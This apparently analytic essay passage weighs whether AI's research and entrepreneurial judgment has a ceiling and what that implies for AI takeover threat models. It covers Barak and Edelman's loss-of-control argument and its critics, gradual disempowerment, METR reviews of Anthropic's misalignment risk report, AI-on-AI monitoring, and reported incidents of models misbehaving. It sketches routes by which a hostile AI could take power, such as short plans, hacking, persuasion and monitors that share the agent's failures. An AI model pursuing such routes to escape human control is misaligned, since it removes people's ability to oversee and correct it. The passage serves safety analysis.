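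AI has done better at predicting what an experiment will find, which is one way to estimate an idea's prospects. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues showed models and neuroscientists two versions of a study's abstract, one real and one with altered findings. The models picked the real one 81% of the time and the experts 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. The altered versions may have contained clues in their wording, so the test does not show that models could predict a result before anyone had written it up.

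A later test was closer to the decision a research manager faces. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could predict which of two competing methods would perform better. Off-the-shelf models did no better than guessing. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on the outcomes of about 6,000 earlier pairs, with a tool for finding related papers, was right 64% of the time on questions about language processing, compared with 49% for human experts. It also scored about 64% on unpublished ideas, whose results it could not have read.

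The untrained models seemed unable to tell which ideas would work, but training on past outcomes gave them some ability to do so. This is important evidence against a fixed limit on judgment. However, somebody had already proposed both methods and chosen the tests that would decide between them. The system learned to pick the better method, which is easier than deciding whether the problem matters.

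### Will cheaper feedback close the gap?

The failures in open-ended research could reflect a lasting weakness in choosing and redirecting projects, or a shortage of training data. If the cause is a shortage of data, the gap should shrink as feedback becomes easier to obtain.

The main evidence for a lasting weakness is that the agents received good criticism and used it badly, so more reviews of the same kind would not have helped them. Research questions are also hard to grade, and people judge their quality inconsistently. If two NeurIPS committees disagree about a quarter of papers, a model trained on one committee's decisions will learn that committee's tastes along with any real standard of quality. In a truly new field, it may take decades to learn whether the first questions were worth asking.

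However, AI has improved quickly on tasks that are less clearly defined than proofs. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the best models met 65% of the requirements on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, which include planning research projects. An Epoch AI researcher had earlier run a similar test with fewer tasks, and AI failed all of them. The two sets of tasks differ, so the improvement is hard to measure exactly.

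AI also seems to be speeding up AI development as a whole. According to The Rundown AI, the evaluation group METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times the historical rate on clearly defined tasks (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises that the report found no strong diminishing returns so far. This counts against the diminishing-returns version of the ceiling claim, at least in this field. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, concludes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic has probably passed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

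These estimates don't show that AI chooses research problems well. Researchers who get their experimental results in half the time can make faster progress even if they still choose every experiment themselves. METR's study was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic removed much of the most informative evidence from the public version. Progress on clearly defined tasks may also fail to carry over to research with vague goals.

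Kirgis and colleagues suggest that if AI reviewers can reliably recognise good research, developers could use the reviewers' verdicts as rewards to improve models' judgment, much as they use checkable answers to train models in mathematics. Their experiment could not show that reviewers recognise good research, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. Developers would need to test reviewers on a mix of strong and weak papers, preferably ones whose later influence is known to the testers but not to the model.

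On balance, the evidence suggests that the gap is shrinking in judging methods and predicting results, since training on a few thousand outcomes has already helped. The evidence is much less clear for choosing problems, because nobody has a comparable collection of research questions with reliable scores. Such a collection would also have to include questions that scientists considered and dropped, which they rarely publish.

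Business has an advantage over science here, because sales and losses show fairly soon whether an offer was worth making. The mechanic will know within months whether couriers want to rent bikes, while scientists can argue for years about whether a result matters. But a laboratory can often try an idea on a small model before paying for a large one. The mechanic could start with four bikes instead of forty, but four may be too few to promise a replacement within the hour, and then the trial would not test the idea.

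## What a ceiling would mean for accounts of AI takeover

An AI system that tried to take power from people would have to manage something far larger than a café or a research project, while opponents worked to stop it. If AI can't exercise entrepreneurial judgment, or gains little from having more of it, some fears about takeover are much less justified. How many fears this weakens depends on the takeover threat model, which is the step-by-step account of how AI systems could come to hold power that people cannot take back.

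Barak and Edelman made the fullest case for reassurance in their 2022 essay. They expect AI to surpass people at software engineering, hacking and parts of scientific discovery, and they worry about what people will do with it. But they doubt the "loss of control" scenario, in which AI systems pursue long-term goals of their own and overpower humanity.

### Two hypotheses about loss of control

Barak and Edelman divide goals by how soon someone can judge the result. Winning a chess game, designing a bridge and choosing this week's shares are short-term goals. A bridge has to stand for decades, but engineers can test the design before construction. Maximising a company's value over ten years is a long-term goal, because nobody can assess the strategy with confidence until the company has carried it out. Taking over the world would need planning on a similar scale.

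They argue that loss of control requires two hypotheses to be true:

1. Someone will build a powerful AI that has long-term goals.
2. In several key domains, only AIs with long-term goals will be powerful.

Barak and Edelman accept the first for the sake of argument and dispute the second. The second matters because a hostile AI would face people who have their own AI for writing code, securing computers and predicting consequences. If these short-term tools match the hostile AI at everything except long-term planning, then planning is the only advantage it has left, and Barak and Edelman expect that advantage to be small.

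They compare an AI adviser with an AI chief executive. An adviser might suggest that the bicycle mechanic rent out bikes at a loss for three months to win over most of the city's couriers. The mechanic can follow the reasoning and check each month whether customers are arriving. An AI chief executive might follow a plan that makes sense only at the end, as when a chess program gives up its queen, and the owner would have to trust it blindly until then. The chess program can justify the sacrifice by searching the possible replies, but the mechanic's rivals can reply in ways that no search included, so an elaborate plan may well break down before it succeeds.

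Barak and Edelman also think people could get most of the benefits of a long-term system without using one. Researchers might extract the parts that do short-term work, and a simple program can often check an answer that only a powerful system could find. The idea of extraction is based on early research into what networks represent internally, and that research is a long way from producing a tool as good as the whole system.

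They also don't expect long-term goals to appear by accident. Suppose an AI programmer earns a reward for each piece of code that passes its tests. It has no reason to fail one task to make later ones easier, because training scores every task separately.

### Do leaders need exceptional intelligence?

Barak and Edelman use Swedish army scores for nine occupations as evidence for diminishing returns, and their table also gives earnings. They think the politicians and chief executives make longer-term decisions than the other four groups.

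| Occupation | Standard deviations above average | Annual earnings (kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679,000 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802,000 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675,000 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046,000 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926,000 |
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640,000 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568,000 |
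| Economists | 1.0 | 530,000 |
| Political scientists | 0.9 | 513,000 |

The leaders earn more than the professionals but mostly score lower. A reader of the LessWrong version of Barak and Edelman's essay pointed out that this would happen even if intelligence helped leaders at every level. If firms also want charisma, experience or luck, selecting for them lowers the average score.

To see how large this effect can be, suppose firms choose the most suitable one man in a thousand, and suitability has a correlation of only 0.25 with the cognitive score. The chosen men will average about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean in suitability but only 0.84 in the score, almost exactly the figure for chief executives of large firms. On these assumptions, the score accounts for about 6% of the variation in suitability. That supports Barak and Edelman's view that quick information processing is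 not the key to leadership among people, but not the stronger view that faster processing would bring no benefit.

The earnings also complicate their argument. The largest firms pay their chief executives nearly three times as much as the smallest do, so the largest firms seem to think the choice of leader matters a great deal. If an AI system could supply more of whatever quality they are paying for, it would be valuable even if that quality were not intelligence in the army's sense.

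### What has changed since 2022

Barak and Edelman wrote that reinforcement learning had seen "very limited success outside specific realms such as games", and that the most exciting advances came from other methods. This premise is out of date, because developers have since used reinforcement learning to train models in mathematics and programming. But the largest gains came on work with checkable results, where they expected AI to have its advantage.

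AI can also complete longer tasks than before. Agents at OpenAI now finish about a third of the tasks they are given that would take a person four to eight hours. Those tasks are far shorter than the years-long horizons at which Barak and Edelman expect returns to diminish, but "short-term AI" now covers more than it did in 2022.

A footnote in the essay raises a problem for its central comparison. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a human and a chess program consistently beat programs playing alone. No major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero appeared. Barak and Edelman write that this is presumably because the human would be unnecessary. An AI-assisted person can therefore keep up with an AI system for years and then stop contributing anything.

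Forecasting may be at an intermediate stage. Metaculus's AI-assisted professionals and its bots nearly tied, as Barak and Edelman would have predicted, but the same result would appear if the professionals were adding nothing to their AI tools. Testing this would require comparing the professionals' forecasts with those their tools produce on their own. The equivalent test in business, Barak and Edelman's contest between two firms, is still a thought experiment.

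### A hostile system could keep its plans short

Some replies to the essay dispute the ceiling itself. Vanessa Kosoy argued that Barak and Edelman had misapplied chaos theory. A weather forecast eventually becomes no better than the seasonal average, because small errors grow and the weather stays within fixed bounds. Kosoy argued that wealth and technology have no such bounds on the scale that matters, and have kept growing for a long time. Barak replied that the future consists of a trend, which a simple rule captures well, and noise, which nobody can predict.

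This answer deals with prediction better than with planning. A company can keep a cash reserve against events it can't predict, or try four versions of a product when it can't tell which one will sell. A better planner might gain by preparing for more possible futures, even without knowing which one would come. How much it would gain has to be tested, and no test of AI systems has yet covered plans that last for years.

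A reader of the essay on Barak and Edelman's site objected that an AI system has to find only one long plan that works, so Barak and Edelman would need to rule out every such plan. If each of 100 independent attempts had a 1% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 63% of the time. But attempts to seize power are not independent, because people who notice one failure will be on guard against the next. An AI system that is caught may get no second attempt, unlike a founder, who can start another company after going bankrupt.

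Another reply is stronger because it accepts the ceiling. A system with no advantage in long-term planning would make simple, short plans that use the skills in which it does have an advantage. If some short plan is enough, loss of control does not require the second hypothesis. Barak and Edelman would have to answer that people with equally good short-term tools would block such plans. That depends on whether those people have secured their systems in advance and whether their tools are reliable.

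Commenters also questioned whether an AI's goals would stay short-term. A business wants software that still works next month, so it has a reason to train its AI on later results. Each time it does, the training rewards planning further ahead, even though nobody meant to build a long-term planner.

The need for trust supports Barak and Edelman's side. One commenter expected people with AI advisers to beat an equally capable AI system, because others would be more willing to deal with people. Another asked how easily a "human with AI advisor" becomes an "AI with a human peripheral". If the mechanic approves every suggestion without reading it, the AI makes the decisions even though a human owns the business.

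### Forecasting and persuasion as proposed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion through a different argument. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they say there are few real-world cognitive tasks on which human limitations are so severe that AI can far surpass people, as it did in chess. They also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest.

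In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor explain why forecasting differs from chess. A chess program gains from calculating enormous numbers of moves, whereas the calculations behind a good forecast are fairly simple. Once experts have good data, training and basic software, no one else can forecast much more accurately than they do.

Scott Alexander replied that evolution never selected people for the best possible Brier score, so there is no reason to think they have reached it. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human intelligence is special because of people's mastery of tools, including AI, rather than their biology, so advances in AI could improve human forecasts as well as AI ones. This answer makes the prediction harder to test, because a team that copies a superhuman AI's forecasts will tie with it by definition. The prediction is informative only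 if the team uses simple tools, as the original wording specified.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, argues that the predictions about forecasting and persuasion have already failed or soon will. This is premature for forecasting, where AI has roughly matched the best people but has not clearly passed them. The evidence for the reply's claim about persuasion is stronger.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. The experiments compared AI systems with ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and debaters from world championships. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even though the experts chose their issues, did research in advance, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses. They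 were also more than three times as effective as canvassers from a British fundraising firm at raising real donations for Save the Children.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from supplying more information, faster. In a follow-up, experts practised against the AI that had beaten them, reviewed their own records and saw what it would have said at key moments, but they still lost. They could match the AI only when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length.

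Barak and Edelman doubted that superior intelligence helps much with persuasion, because it helps little in getting a dog to give up a bone. But people, unlike dogs, can read arguments, and these experiments are good evidence that speed and volume matter in written persuasion. The results don't quite refute Narayanan and Kapoor, because few donors would say that giving money to a children's charity is against their own interests. The study also covers only text, and an official who can consult colleagues might be harder to persuade than a participant alone with a chatbot.

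Even a clear failure of these predictions would not refute most of Narayanan and Kapoor's position. They expect AI's effects to be gradual even if its abilities keep growing quickly, because companies and governments take time to adopt it. They also say that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the systems themselves. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claims that adoption will be slow, that progress has strict speed limits, and that people can control AI safely without first giving it the right goals.

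### Which threat models need AI to have judgment?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes the opposing view. According to Barak and Edelman, he lists several "cognitive superpowers" that an AI system might develop, including hacking, technology research, economic productivity, improving AI and social manipulation. Another is "strategizing", the ability to make long-term plans that achieve distant goals. Barak and Edelman's ceiling applies mainly to strategizing, so it matters most for threat models in which AI needs that ability.

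| Threat model | Must the AI have entrepreneurial judgment? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One system out-plans humanity | Yes, and more of it than people have | It must conceive a plan, estimate its chances and revise it for years against opponents |
| Rapid self-improvement through automated research | Partly | Many experiments have measurable results, but someone must choose the directions |
| Superiority in hacking or persuasion | Little for the skill, more for keeping power | Results come quickly, but holding on to power means adapting to how people respond |
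| Gradual handover to many systems | No | People hand over decisions one at a time, and no system needs an overall plan |
| AI working with people who supply the judgment | No | The people choose the aim, and the AI supplies skill and labour |

Either the in-principle or the diminishing-returns version of the ceiling claim would make the first threat model much less likely. A system that planned only as well as the best people would have no planning advantage over a well-equipped government. It might still have other advantages, such as running many copies of itself. A small edge in judgment can also compound over thousands of uses.

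A ceiling on judgment changes little for hacking, because an attempt either works or fails and the result is known quickly. It matters more whether defenders improve as fast as attackers. Barak and Edelman favour spending more on prevention, including software with computer-checked proofs of its security. They point out that this work would also protect against malicious people, so it is worth doing even if AI never turns hostile.

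### Automated research with people choosing the direction

Self-improvement is harder to classify. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had previously evaluated could solve. On a more open-ended research task, however, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Other tests of automated research have shown a similar weakness.

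People can make up for AI's poor judgment by choosing the research directions themselves. Suppose these choices take 10% of a research team's time, and AI does the other 90% of the work ten times as fast. The project then takes 10% + 9% = 19% of the original time, so research goes about five times faster. Even infinitely fast AI could not speed up research more than tenfold while people made the choices at their old pace. In this example, a ceiling on AI judgment would limit the acceleration, but research could still speed up enough to leave governments and safety researchers much less time to react.

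AI self-improvement might be limited even without a ceiling on judgment. Barak and Edelman argue that if progress depends mainly on computing power, a system cannot improve itself indefinitely by rewriting its own code. Narayanan and Kapoor think self-improvement will not lead to superintelligence, because better technical design can't remove the outside obstacles to building and using powerful systems.

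In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from the models it had in mid-July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research. A companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reported that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about it.

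### Handing over decisions one at a time

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how people could lose influence without any hostile AI or any single transformative advance. As AI does more of the work in companies, governments and other institutions, these institutions depend less on people and become harder for people to steer. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this kind of risk as unintentional and involving many systems. In the pathway it describes, AI displaces workers, who lose their autonomy and eventually the means to pay for basic needs.

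The mechanic's business shows how this could begin without the AI planning to take over the business. The mechanic lets an AI system order spare parts because it is cheaper than an employee, then lets it set prices because rivals change theirs every hour. A year later, it also decides which couriers get credit. Each step may be sensible, and at first the mechanic can reverse any of them. After a few years, nobody in the firm may remember how to do these jobs, and a competitor that kept people in charge may have closed.

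This threat model requires only that AI match people, and a less capable AI may be enough if it is much cheaper. The diminishing-returns version of the ceiling claim therefore gives little reason to dismiss the threat. Even Narayanan, who rejects fears of impending superintelligence, has described a future in which chief executives seemingly leave most big decisions to AI systems, according to *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

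The in-principle version would protect people better. Firms that gave important decisions to systems without judgment would tend to lose money, and some would hand the decisions back to people. This safeguard works only where failures are quick and visible, as when a shop runs out of cash. A government department can make poor decisions for years before anyone traces the harm to its software. A ceiling could make matters worse there if officials handed over decisions that AI was bad at.

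*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, says that accounts of gradual disempowerment share the assumption that AI progress continues without interruption. That assumption is compatible with Kulveit et al.'s claim that no single great advance is necessary, since many small ones could add up. But if progress reached a ceiling while AI systems still needed close supervision, institutions would go on needing people, and those people would keep some bargaining power.

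### When people supply the judgment

Even if AI can never decide whether to be an entrepreneur, as the Austrian economists claim, a person could still use AI to seize power, because that person has already made that kind of decision. People trying to seize power have usually needed soldiers, officials and engineers, many of whom could refuse to help. If AI did more of that work, fewer people would be able to refuse.

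Barak and Edelman leave the danger of people misusing AI out of their main argument, but they take it seriously, noting that people of very doubtful moral judgment, including Joseph Stalin, have controlled nuclear weapons. They expect human strategy combined with short-term AI to be formidable enough to hold off a hostile AI system. By the same reasoning, the combination would be just as formidable if used by someone trying to overthrow a government. Whether this counts as an AI takeover is partly a matter of definition, but people could lose power permanently either way.

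### If the limit is temporary

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the risk that misaligned models, whose goals differ from what people intended, could cause catastrophic harm in high-stakes settings. The company rated this risk "low", up from "very low" in February (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*).

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's assessment in October as *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or training in good behaviour. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

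The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review, although Jurkovic and colleagues say the company removed nothing and their conclusions did not change. "Limited capabilities" also covers much more than entrepreneurial judgment. The review is therefore evidence, broadly, that current systems have a ceiling, but it gives no reason to expect that ceiling to last.

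A safety argument based on what models can't do has to be reassessed whenever they improve. Anthropic's report covered models up to 15 July, and METR's review appeared 97 days later. Suppose each new generation of models has a 20% chance of removing the limit that keeps the risk low. After three generations, the chance that the limit still holds is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. The 20% is invented, but nobody has a reliable figure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that the risk is hard to bound with confidence even over months. Anthropic lists sudden changes in capability among the limitations of its analysis.

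Measuring the limit also gets harder as models improve. The 38 tasks that METR gave Mythos 5 were too easy to show the most it could do, and METR would have needed to develop more hard tasks to find out. At some point evaluators can no longer show that a model is too weak to be dangerous, and need evidence that it is safe despite being capable. Narayanan and Kapoor think this should be achievable, because controlling AI without perfecting its goals "doesn't even seem particularly hard". The METR review suggests that in mid-2026 a leading company's safeguards were not yet strong enough to be the main reason for confidence in safety, though this doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor.

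According to Cotra, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some reinforcement learning to improve safety after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved. Barak and Edelman propose building powerful systems that work only over short horizons and using them to monitor other AI, which could also help while the limit lasts. The monitors would have to fail in different ways from the systems they watch, whereas the supervising agent in Anthropic's office shop failed in the same ways as the agent it supervised.

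The success of AI-run businesses would be a poor warning of AI takeover. A shop that earned steady profits without human help would be a sign that AI had gained the judgment needed to out-plan people. But that sign might come late, because companies test stronger models internally than the public can use. AI could also become dangerous through hacking, persuasion or the gradual handover of decisions while its shops were still losing money.
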